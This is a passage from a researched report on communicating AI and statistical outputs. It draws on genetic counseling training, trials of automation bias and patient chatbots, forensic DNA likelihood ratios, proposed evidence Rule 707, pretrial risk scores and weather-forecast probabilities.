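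Students usually practice first on simulated patients, who are lay people trained to play a patient consistently. At MUSC, a medical university in South Carolina, pairs of students counsel simulated patients by video or phone from the second semester, then begin placements in the summer.

### Which parts of the training have evidence behind them

Much of this system rests on professional judgment. A task force drew up the competencies after surveying counselors, about 200 of whom replied, so the list reflects what people in the profession think counselors need. No study described here compares counselors who trained on 50 cases with those who trained on 30 or 80. ACGC requires a program's exam pass rate to be no more than 5 percentage points below the national rate in at least four of the last six rounds. It first proposed 10 points, based on practice in nursing and pharmacy, and tightened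 the rule after public comments.

Simulated patients have more research behind them, but most of it is weak. Williams and Song (2016), in *Are simulated patients effective in facilitating development of clinical competence*, found 33 studies of healthcare students. Twenty were cross-sectional, so they measured students only once and couldn't show improvement. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Role-playing is an effective instructional strategy for genetic counseling training*, tested Chinese medical students before and after a course built on role-play, and surveyed 324 of them about it. This design can show that students learned something, but not that role-play taught them more than another method would have. *Implementing a prebrief for cultural humility in standardized patient sessions* cites evidence that simulated patients are more satisfied with students who use more patient-centered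 communication, but satisfaction has been a poor guide to other outcomes throughout this field.

Better evidence comes from short courses for other professionals. *A systematic review of communication interventions to help healthcare professionals* (Starkings, Shilling and colleagues, 2020) found seven papers evaluating six courses on discussing genetic testing for breast cancer, and rated all of them weak.

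The largest randomized study enrolled 155 American primary care physicians. Half took a six-hour online course, and the others studied related topics on their own. About a month later, each physician saw a simulated patient. Those who had taken the course more often explained the benefits of genetic counseling (78% against 61%). When the patient asked what they would do in her place, fewer said outright that they would get tested (33% against 54%). But they did worse at asking whether she had Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry (13% against 34%), which makes a harmful BRCA variant more likely.

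Any benefit may also fade. One month after a one-day course with role-play, GPs in a Dutch study did better with a simulated patient than GPs who had not taken it. At three months, a simple comparison no longer showed a difference. An effect remained after adjustment for starting scores, but it had shrunk from 0.34 to 0.28 standard deviations. Only 18 of the 42 GPs in the comparison group finished the study, so we can't tell from it how long the skill lasts.

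Two training programs raised participants' confidence more reliably than their skill. After a three-day course in Korea, participants were more confident about counseling and knew more about what to discuss before a genetic test. But their scores on what to discuss after a test, the part most like explaining an AI output, fell from 9.7 to 8.8 out of 12. In an American program for medical students, 95% reported more confidence. When they gave a simulated patient her result, 96% could describe the medical risks and options, but only 60% could explain her risk of cancer or respond to her emotions.

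None of the six courses measured what real patients understood afterwards. Starkings and colleagues add that the papers rarely specified which communication skills the courses taught, so another hospital would struggle to copy even a successful course.

### Teaching doctors to work with risk figures

Doctors can quickly learn to work out what a test result means if they are taught with counts of people, known as natural frequencies. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer asked 160 gynecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Before a training session on natural frequencies, 21% chose the best answer, and afterwards 87% did. The study had no comparison group, and the doctors were retested too soon after the session to show whether they would still remember the method a year later.

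Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reported in 2001 that people who used a computer tutorial to practice turning probabilities into counts improved more than people who practiced putting the probabilities into Bayes' rule. The group that practiced with counts also kept more of its improvement over the following weeks.

These results are about getting the right answer, which is only the first step. A doctor who correctly works out that 8 in 100 flagged people are sick may still tell the patient only that she "tested positive." Training in risk figures is short and seems to work, so it belongs in any course for explainers, but it can't replace practice in talking to people.

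### A trial of physicians trained in AI

Teaching physicians about the weaknesses of language models may not stop them from trusting wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

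Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 physicians and deliberately inserted errors into three of the six for the other 22. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

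Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

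These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, physicians who received wrong advice were about 29 points less likely to reach the correct diagnosis in the cases with errors.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomized trial with the same limit, since all 60 physicians had been through AI training.

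The study also had no group without AI. Some physicians got correct advice in all six cases and the others got it in only three, so some of the difference may come from missing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. A real program would also rarely be wrong half the time. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting, which probably made them more careful than usual.

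The trial still shows that a 20-hour course doesn't make physicians safe from an AI's mistakes, so a hospital can't rely on such a course alone. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, which reproduces the trial's registration, lists fatigue, time pressure and the sense that someone else shares responsibility among the causes of automation bias. Knowing that AI can be wrong removes none of these, which may be one reason the course isn't enough. Training probably has to include repeated practice at finding errors, backed by the safeguards described earlier, such as recording a judgment before seeing the output.

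### What counselors learn about AI

Genetic counselors have little formal preparation for AI. ACGC's required curriculum includes "computerized tools" but does not mention AI. The Canadian Board of Genetic Counselling's *Core Competencies for Genetic Counsellors in Canada* (2025) requires skill in risk communication but does not mention AI either.

Daley, Griswold and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, surveyed 217 North American genetic counselors and students between October 2024 and April 2025. More than a third had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT in clinical work, mostly to write text or look things up. Only 8.2% of those who answered the question had received training on chatbots designed for clinical genetics. Respondents most wanted guidance on ethical use and training in interpreting chatbot output. Only about 15% of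 the counselors invited took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

Genetic counselors' main professional advice on AI comes through continuing education. The National Society of Genetic Counselors' publication, NSGC Perspectives, has summarized a simulation in which clinicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 clinicians failed to deal with the errors in the drafts, and they sent 35% to 45% of the replies unedited. The same issue describes a proposal to sort messages by risk and require clinicians to confirm explicitly that they have checked the riskier ones. A later issue contains a warning about patients who use consumer AI to reanalyze their own genomes, and a question about whether relying on AI could weaken counselors' critical thinking. These articles are sensible reading for counselors, but they don't provide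 practice at catching errors.

### A short course for explainers

The evidence suggests a course of about two days, followed by supervised work. It could have five parts:

1. **Interpreting outputs.** Explainers turn a model's sensitivity and specificity into counts of people, using their own clinic's base rate, until they can do it without help.
2. **Finding mistakes.** They judge a series of cases before and after seeing the AI's output, and learn after each one who was right. Most outputs should be correct, or the exercise will teach people to reject everything. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for medical students that likewise combined a lecture with exercises using a chatbot.
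3. **Explaining.** They explain the same output to several simulated patients, including one who hates numbers and one who wants every detail.
4. **Discovering misunderstandings.** Each simulated patient holds a false belief, such as that a high score is good, and reveals it only if the explainer asks the right kind of question.
5. **Supervised conversations.** A supervisor sits in on the first ten conversations with real patients and asks each patient afterwards what they understood.

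Nobody has tested this combination, and the length is a guess. The second and fourth parts matter most, because the AI-literacy trial and the studies of genetic counseling suggest that those skills remain weak after lectures.

### Testing explainers by what listeners understand

Supervisors usually assess explainers by watching them, but a fluent explanation can leave the listener confused. A better test would score what the listener understood. The listeners should be ordinary people hearing the result for the first time, not simulated patients, who already know the case.

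Suppose an explainer receives ten outputs and explains each to a different listener. Two of the outputs are wrong, and the case notes contain a clue that reveals it, such as an age that doesn't match the patient's. An hour later, someone else asks each listener what the program found, about how many of 100 people with that result have the disease, what they would do next, and what might make the result wrong in their case. The score has three parts:

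- how many listeners answered correctly;
- how many would act on a wrong output;
- how many would ignore a correct one.

Another group should see only the program's screen, without an explainer. If 7 in 10 people in both groups understand the result, the explainer did not improve understanding.

Ten listeners are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank explainers. If 8 of 10 understood, the explainer's true success rate could be between about 44% and 97%. To evaluate the course, a hospital could randomly assign 20 explainers to take it now or later and pool the results from their 200 listeners. It should repeat the test after three months, because the Dutch GPs' advantage had shrunk by then.

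### A chatbot in place of a counselor

Well-trained explainers are scarce. Daley and colleagues cite research in which genetic counselors spent about a quarter of their time on administrative and repetitive tasks that others could do. If software did all of that work, a clinic with four counselors would free up about one counselor's time.

*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that software can take over part of a genetic counselor's job. The study included 3,073 healthy patients in Utah and New York whose family history qualified them for genetic testing. Half were invited to speak with a genetic counselor, usually by phone, before deciding on the test. The other half received a link to a chatbot that covered the same information.

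| | Chatbot | Counselor |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the chat or appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% |
| Ordered a test | 15.0% | 18.1% |
| Completed a test | 12.3% | 13.6% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count the two groups as equivalent if they differed by no more than 11 points in finishing the chat or appointment and no more than 5 points in completing a test. Both results met that standard. However, significantly fewer people in the chatbot group ordered a test. About 48 of every 100 people who finished the chat completed a test, compared with 57 of every 100 who saw a counselor. Counselors may have answered doubts that the chatbot missed, or they may have steered some people toward testing. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, and a higher rate of testing isn't necessarily better.

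Uptake also doesn't measure understanding, which was not one of the trial's outcomes. The chatbot was very different from ChatGPT. Specialists wrote its content, including answers to questions they expected, and it forwarded any other question to the genetic counseling team. It therefore couldn't make up facts, although an error in the script would have reached everyone. It explained a test people had not yet taken, and never had to give anyone a worrying result.

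Software doesn't automatically widen access, either. About three-quarters of patients in each group never finished the chat or the appointment. Participants needed a patient portal account, 96% lived in urban areas, and almost 99% preferred English, so the study included few of the people who find it hardest to reach a counselor.

In the Ohio trial described earlier, short videos followed by a patient-led session did better than usual counseling. This suggests a useful compromise in which software covers the standard material first, leaving the counselor more time for what is specific to the patient.

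### When people ask a language model themselves

A language model can answer questions that no scriptwriter expected, but people don't always manage to get the relevant information out of it. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in *Nature Medicine* by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues. They gave 1,298 UK participants scenarios involving conditions from the common cold to gallstones. Participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or call an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

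| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than those who used their normal resources. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers.

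A trained explainer might close part of this gap by asking for the missing details, as a doctor does when taking a history. But no clinician took part in the conversations, so the trial didn't measure how much one would have helped. The models tested are also several generations old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with members of the public, because the old models' high scores when tested alone did not predict how well people would do with them.

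### Language models as writers of explanations

A language model can also write the explanation of another model's output. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems had reached their decisions, with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, people felt they understood the system better (by 0.35 points on a five-point scale) and trusted it more (by 0.26 points). Those with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

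The experiment measured how well people felt they understood, not whether they were right. This matters because the increase in trust seemed to come largely from that feeling. If a fluent text makes people feel they understand even when the AI's output is wrong, it will increase overtrust, as the written explanations in the skin cancer study did.

Readability is easier to fix. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches telling imaginary patients about a diagnosis. The speeches were generally written at a US grade level of 9 to 13, while guidelines recommend 6 to 8. When the instructions said that the patient had at most a high school education, Claude's average fell to 6.8 on one common readability formula. The instructions never asked for plain language, so an explainer who does ask may get simpler text. However, these formulas measure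 features such as word and sentence length, so text that scores well can still mislead.

Neither experiment tested readers on both the AI's text and an expert's, which is the comparison a clinic needs. *An Underexplored Frontier* (Zhan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 12 studies of language models that inform patients about rare diseases. Most of the studies scored the models' answers for accuracy, but few assessed readability, empathy or communication quality. For now, a language model is best used to write a first draft that the explainer checks line by line.

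### What patients and counselors think of chatbots

Most patients who have met a genetic counselor prefer one to software. NSGC (2025) reports a survey in which 358 of 383 such patients (93.5%) thought an AI chatbot could not give them the same information, and 90% thought the same of educational videos. They valued emotional support, answers about their own situation and help with practical arrangements. In a smaller survey of 61 patients and parents, 26% had used a chatbot for health questions, including questions about test results. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust AI to be honest about what it doesn't know."

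The society represents counselors, and most people in the larger survey were comparing a service they had used with one they had only imagined. In the trial by Kaphingst and colleagues, only eight of the people who opened the chatbot asked to speak to a counselor. Those people were healthy and hadn't yet received a result, so the findings can both be true. Many people seem content to get background information from software but want a person for news about themselves.

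Counselors divide the work between people and software in much the same way. In the survey by Daley and colleagues, 40.7% were confident that a genetics chatbot could gather a family history, but only 2.5% trusted one to disclose a harmful variant or a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). The most common concern, which 85.6% shared, was that a chatbot can't tell whether the patient has understood. Counselors have a professional interest in doubting chatbots, but the earlier evidence on how patients misread VUS results supports their caution.

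### Dividing the work

How much a mistake would cost and how unclear the result is should decide who explains it.

| | The result has a clear meaning | The meaning is uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **A misunderstanding would do little harm** | Software explains, and a person is available on request. Example: how a screening test works. | Software explains, and a person contacts anyone who can't say what happens next. Example: a blurred photograph that the patient needs to retake. |
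| **A misunderstanding could do serious harm** | A person gives the result, after software has covered the background. Example: a confirmed harmful BRCA variant. | A person with specialist training handles the whole conversation. Example: a VUS in a patient who is considering surgery. |

The right category also depends on the listener. Software should hand the conversation to a person if the listener is distressed, misstates the result when asked what it means, or mentions a fact the program didn't have. Cynthia's 32% belongs in the bottom right of the table because the number is uncertain, the illness is serious, and a patient who fears losing her child may not tell a chat program.

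The strongest objection is that a person may not be available. If the wait for a counselor is three months, patients will turn to a search engine or a general chatbot in the meantime. A scripted program that explains the result the same day and books the appointment is probably better than no explanation, even for a serious result, as long as an urgent result still triggers a phone call. A clinic that uses software this way should say plainly that it is a stopgap.

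A human explainer also has to add something to what the software provides, because a clinician who forwards an AI-drafted message unread costs more than the software and catches no more errors. Clinics can use the listener test described above to choose between them, since it works equally well for a nurse, a chatbot, or a nurse who uses a chatbot. If listeners understand a certain kind of result just as well from software, and are no more likely to act on its mistakes, the clinic can let software explain those results and give the clinicians' time to patients like Cynthia.

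## What carries over from genetic testing to AI, and from medicine to courts and forecasting

Much of the advice so far comes from genetic counseling, where explainers have advantages that Cynthia's nurse may lack. Their results come from accredited laboratories, findings are classified by shared rules, and the tests' error rates change slowly. Counselors can often say what causes a risk, they have time with each client, and many have no stake in selling the test. When someone explaining an AI output lacks one of these advantages, some of the advice applies less well.

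### Laboratories, categories and error rates

American laboratories need a federal certificate to test patients' samples, and they must regularly check their accuracy, often by analyzing samples whose contents the test's organizers already know. A counselor can therefore usually assume that a variant on the report really is in the patient's DNA. Few hospitals check AI models this way. The FDA reviews some models before sale, and in 2024 the American College of Radiology began recognizing hospitals that follow its guidelines for using AI, but that program is voluntary. Someone explaining an AI output therefore has to ask first whether the model works on their hospital's equipment.

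Even in genetics, accreditation shows only that a laboratory measures DNA well. Prenatal laboratories did, yet most of their positive results for some rare conditions were wrong. A similar scheme for AI would catch broken software, but explainers would still have to work out the predictive value of the AI's outputs.

Genetic laboratories also share a vocabulary. Since 2015 they have sorted variants into five categories, from benign to pathogenic, and "likely pathogenic" means at least 90% certainty that the variant causes disease. Laboratories still disagree about how to classify some variants. When Laura Amendola and colleagues (2016) had nine laboratories classify 99 variants, all the laboratories that assessed a variant chose the same category in only 34% of cases at first, and in 71% after discussion. AI vendors have no common categories, so each decides what "high risk" means. A hospital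 can give the same leaflet to every patient with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), whichever laboratory found it, but it needs a separate leaflet for each AI product.

Error rates are also less stable in AI than in genetic testing. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) includes work with the philosopher Robert Sparrow on medical systems that keep learning after installation, so their performance can vary over time and between hospitals. Ordinary updates cause a milder version of this problem. If a clinic spent a year following up the 108 flagged people in the worked example, an update the next day could make its figure of 8 in 100 obsolete. This makes the advice to use local figures harder to follow than in genetics.

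### Causes, time and independence

A counselor can explain that BRCA1 helps cells repair damaged DNA, that a harmful change weakens the repair, and that each child of a carrier has an even chance of inheriting it. The counselor can then answer questions that the test report does not, such as why looking like her mother tells a woman nothing about whether she inherited her mother's variant. With an opaque model, the explainer has no comparable account. If Cynthia's score came from such a model and she asked whether sleeping better would lower her risk, the nurse would have to answer from medical knowledge about depression. Correcting a listener's mistaken theory is harder with AI because the explainer often has no better theory to offer.

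Time is also scarcer. A genetic counseling appointment can last an hour, while the Turkish nurses' talk about AI took 5 to 7 minutes. The cardiologist Eric Topol expects AI to relieve doctors of clerical work and restore their connection with patients. Hatherley argues, on philosophical rather than empirical grounds, that AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication. Either way, explainers shouldn't count on time that AI hasn't yet freed. When only a minute is left, asking listeners what the result means to them is probably more useful than giving them another statistic.

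Even genetic counselors are not always independent. Some work for testing companies, where they advise doctors on which test to order and explain results to patients by phone. They may do this well, but their employer earns more when people take tests, and patients may not realize that the counselor works for the company. A nurse explaining an AI score rarely works for the vendor, but the nurse's hospital may have paid for the system, and the vendor may have supplied the staff training and the only accuracy figures. Explainers can deal with part of this by saying where a figure comes from: "The company that makes the program measured this, and nobody else has checked it."

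### Polygenic scores, the closest match

Some genetic results lack the same advantages that AI lacks. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants on the risk of a disease. Researchers first compare the DNA of large numbers of people with and without the disease, and estimate how much each variant changes the odds. The score is then:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the logarithm of the factor by which each copy multiplies the odds. Suppose a person has two copies of a variant that raises the odds by 10% per copy, one copy of another that raises them by 5%, and one copy of a third that lowers them by 8%. The combined factor is 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.05 × 0.92 ≈ 1.17, so the person's odds are about 17% higher than those of someone with none of the three variants. Real scores use dozens to millions of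 variants.

Laboratories often report a percentile, which listeners can easily mistake for a risk. Nasim Mavaddat and colleagues (2019) built a breast cancer score from 313 variants. Women in the top 1% of scores had a lifetime risk of about 33%, so about two in three would never develop the disease. The score's AUROC was 0.63, far below the 0.94 of Cynthia's depression model.

Genetic scores are less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies, most of whom had European ancestry. Alicia Martin and colleagues (2019) found that scores for a range of traits were about half as accurate in people of East Asian ancestry, and less than a quarter as accurate in people of African ancestry. One reason is that many variants in a score are only markers, which are usually inherited along with a nearby variant that affects the disease, and how often the two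 occur together differs between populations. Researchers may also have missed variants that are rare in the population they studied but common in others, and a person's environment can change a variant's effect.

A label like "European" is too broad to show how accurate a polygenic score will be for a particular patient. Yi Ding and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy declined steadily as people's genetic distance from the original participants grew, even within groups that share one label. The same is probably true of AI models. A model "tested on adults" may become gradually less accurate from 40-year-olds to 90-year-olds.

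Scores that perform equally well in a population can also give the same person very different results. Sarah Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of polygenic scores for coronary heart disease that performed almost equally well overall. One in five people were in the top 5% on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on another. A counselor who explains only the score the laboratory happened to choose would sound far more certain than the evidence justifies.

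In two randomized trials, genetic counselors explained such scores to participants. Iftikhar Kullo and colleagues (2016) gave 203 Minnesotans their ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, calculated from conventional factors either alone or with 28 genetic variants. A counselor explained the risk to each participant, and a physician then discussed statins. Those who also received the genetic score were more likely to start a statin (39% versus 22%) and had lower average cholesterol six months later. In Australia, Amelia Smit and colleagues (2021) gave 1,025 people general advice about skin cancer and randomly assigned some of them to also receive a polygenic score for melanoma and a phone call from a genetic counselor. A year later, the two groups had the same measured exposure to sunlight, although those who received a score reported fewer sunburns and less worry.

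So counselors can deliver these scores without causing much distress, and some people act on them. But the two trials' main outcomes were cholesterol and sun exposure, so neither shows how many people understood what their score meant or how much to rely on it.

### DNA software in court

A crime scene sample often mixes DNA from several people. Older methods weighted every acceptable combination of contributors' DNA equally. *Optimized Semi-Automated Differential DNA Extraction* describes newer software that gives more weight to the combinations that fit the evidence better. The software then reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if somebody else did.

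Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1,000, and 10,000 other men could have left the DNA. About 10 of them would match as well as the suspect does, so without other evidence the chance that he left it is about 1 in 11. Someone who hears that the match is 1,000 times more likely if the suspect left the DNA, and concludes that he almost certainly did, commits the prosecutor's fallacy. Mistaking a test's 90% sensitivity for the chance that a flagged person is sick is the same error.

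A doctor can prevent the mistake by giving the predictive value, but a DNA expert normally can't give the equivalent figure, because the base rate depends on alibis, witnesses and other evidence that the jury has to weigh.

Explaining what a likelihood ratio means doesn't seem to help much. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert's testimony with or without such an explanation. Those who heard it were slightly more likely to change their estimates by the right amount, but just as likely to give answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy.

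Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers and could not identify a best format. People usually gave more weight to higher ratios, but the pattern across studies suggests that they may only notice when a ratio crosses a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. In an experiment described in NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, mock jurors treated ratios of 450 and 495,000 alike, which is consistent with such a threshold. Calling evidence "weak" made the defendant seem less guilty, although weak evidence of guilt should make guilt slightly more likely.

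Jurors' beliefs about a technology also affect how they interpret its numbers. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 people evidence from either DNA or a shoeprint. According to Morrison and colleagues, people gave the same likelihood ratio more weight when it came from DNA, perhaps because they doubted that a shoeprint could be so informative. Jurors may likewise give an AI's likelihood ratio more or less weight depending on what they already think of AI.

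These misunderstandings don't all harm defendants. *Science in the Jury Box* showed videotaped testimony to people who had reported for jury duty. The DNA test in the case would have excluded 99.98% of people. Some jurors reasoned fallaciously, but more of their errors favored the defense than the prosecution. The format of a conclusion may matter less in a full report than in a short extract. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, notes that Bali and Martire found no effect of format when lay people read an entire expert report, a result that conflicts with several earlier studies.

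A track record may be more useful to jurors than a ratio. In experiments with fingerprint evidence, mock jurors made better calibrated judgments when they learned how often examiners' past decisions had been right and wrong. For software, the record has to cover similar samples. Cybergenetics, which makes and sells the DNA program TrueAllele, describes a 2025 hearing about a fatal stabbing in Maryland. The program had calculated a ratio of 419 million for a mixture in which one person had left about ten times as much DNA as each of the other two. The defense argued that nobody had validated the program for such a mixture, but the judge admitted the result. Cybergenetics also reports winning 49 of 51 American challenges. Those rulings decided whether jurors could hear the evidence, not whether the program's answers were correct.

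Two programs can also disagree. In a New York murder case in 2016, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result, while a rival program, STRmix, linked the defendant to the DNA. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the software. The disagreement does not necessarily mean that either program malfunctioned. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* points out that every probability depends on what someone knows and assumes, so a likelihood ratio is "personal".

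An expert could tell jurors: "This result is 1,000 times more likely if the defendant's DNA is in the sample than if it isn't. That isn't the chance that the DNA is his, which also depends on the other evidence. The laboratory has tested the program on mixtures of three people, but not on one as uneven as this." The last sentence may be the most useful, because explanations of the ratio have helped so little.

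### Whether the jury hears from an explainer

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses in American federal courts to use reliable methods, including any AI they rely on. The rule does not clearly apply when someone without expertise reports what a program concluded. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator, which no evidence rule squarely prevents.

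Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) released it for public comment in August 2025 and received mixed replies. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department also thought Rule 702 covered AI evidence, though this is clear only when an expert testifies.

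In May 2026 the committee revised the rule and decided not to advance it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could, in exceptional circumstances, accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, and the other side would get advance notice. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the fall. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

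The draft's explanatory note is still a good checklist for expert witnesses. Under the note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find the result unreliable, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it makes few errors. This matches the earlier advice to offer a track record when reasons are missing.

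The note's suggestion for jurors is weaker. It proposes instructing them that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable. General warnings of this kind have had little effect on people who use chatbots, so a judge would probably do better to name the weakness that matters in the case.

### Risk scores for judges

When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, court officials may present a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant will be arrested again. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) cites an estimate that a third of American counties use such tools. Rule 707 would not cover these scores, because the federal evidence rules don't apply to bail decisions.

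Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether explaining a model's scores improves people's predictions. They trained a model on the records of real defendants and asked 559 online workers to each rate 30 defendants from 0 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendants' profiles. The others also saw the model's score, either alone or with one of four explanations.

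The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so a perfect predictor would score 1. The model scored 0.80, and people without it scored about 0.71. The last column shows how much of that gap each group closed.

| What people saw with the profile | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score alone | 0.76 | 56% |
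| The score and every factor that raised or lowered it | 0.76 | 54% |
| The score and the strongest factor in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |
| The score and three varied changes that would reverse the prediction | 0.75 | 45% |
| The same, but changing only age, prior convictions or severity of the charge | 0.74 | 38% |

Seeing the model's score helped, but no explanation made people significantly more accurate than the score alone. Participants found most of the explanations at least moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did no better. Overall performance was also poor. Someone who answered 5 out of 10 for every defendant would score exactly 0.75, about the same as the people who had the model's help.

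One explanation, which showed three varied changes that would have reversed the model's prediction, did improve people's predictions where the model was wrong. This suggests that explanations could help people notice a model's errors, although Ibrahim and colleagues take it as a sign that explanations could disguise them. People who saw these changes also lowered the model's scores for Black defendants more than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in any other group. Some participants said they expected algorithms to be biased, so they may have been correcting for assumed bias.

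Although none of the participants was a judge and no one's freedom depended on their answers, the main result fits a broader pattern. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed research on professionals who use opaque AI and concluded that techniques for explaining it rarely work in practice. Professionals tend either to rely on the AI too much or to refuse to use it. Simkute recommends that they keep learning about a system by working with its developers.

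An official presenting a pretrial score should be able to give the judge something close to a predictive value, such as "Of every 100 people with this score whom judges released, about 30 were arrested again before trial and about 70 were not." The numbers here are invented, but the wording makes clear that the figure is limited to arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol, and to people whom judges released.

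### Weather forecasters and emergency managers

Weather forecasters probably have the best conditions for explaining model output. They compare several models with each other and with current observations, then brief emergency managers, the officials who close roads, open shelters and order evacuations. Forecasters increasingly use AI models, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physics-based model since February 2025.

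Experiments suggest that people without training can use probabilities in forecasts. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) had students decide whether to pay for salting roads on a series of winter nights or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Students who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the predicted temperature. They also trusted the forecasts more and lost less trust after a forecast error.

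In a 2015 experiment with the same task, LeClerc and Joslyn added advice on whether to salt the roads. Having slightly fewer false alarms did not significantly change how often students followed the advice. Adding a probability made them follow it more often and decide better. A nurse who recommends a test should likewise give the risk. However, the students learned the outcome after every decision, which most patients never do. Real emergency managers also have to consider lives as well as money.

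A probability is useful to emergency managers because they can decide beforehand how high it must be for them to act. If salting the roads costs C and prevents damage of L when they freeze, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of freezing is greater than C ÷ L. If salting costs $1,000 and prevents $6,000 in damage, a town should salt its roads when the chance of freezing exceeds 1 in 6. The forecaster estimates the probability and the town estimates the costs, so neither has to make the other's judgment.

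Long exposure to forecasts doesn't guarantee that people understand them, so even a familiar percentage should come with an explanation of what it is a percentage of. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. It means that rain falls on about 30% of days with such a forecast, but New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. Many people elsewhere thought it would rain for 30% of the day or in 30% of the area.

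### How feedback teaches people when to trust a model

In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Doctors did far worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. Only about one in five of the patients they thought almost certain to have pneumonia had it. Better feedback probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because the forecasters also had better data and models.

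A forecaster states a probability for a defined event, place and period, and learns the next day what happened. After 100 forecasts of a 30% chance of rain, a well-calibrated forecaster should usually have seen between 21 and 39 rainy days, so 55 would mean something is wrong. Sorting the record by model and type of weather shows where the mistakes occur, such as in forecasts of snow near the coast. An emergency manager who hears from the same forecaster every few days can also learn where the mistakes occur, and may start asking about coastal snow without prompting.

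Medicine provides much less feedback on predictions than weather forecasting does. A nurse may never find out what happened to the women whose scores she explained. If she does, treatment may have changed the outcome, whereas acting on a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Suppose 32 of 100 women with Cynthia's score would become depressed without help, and referral prevents half of those cases. The nurse would see 16 cases and could wrongly conclude that the program overestimates the risk. Similarly, a judge who detains everyone with a high score never learns who would have stayed out of trouble if released.

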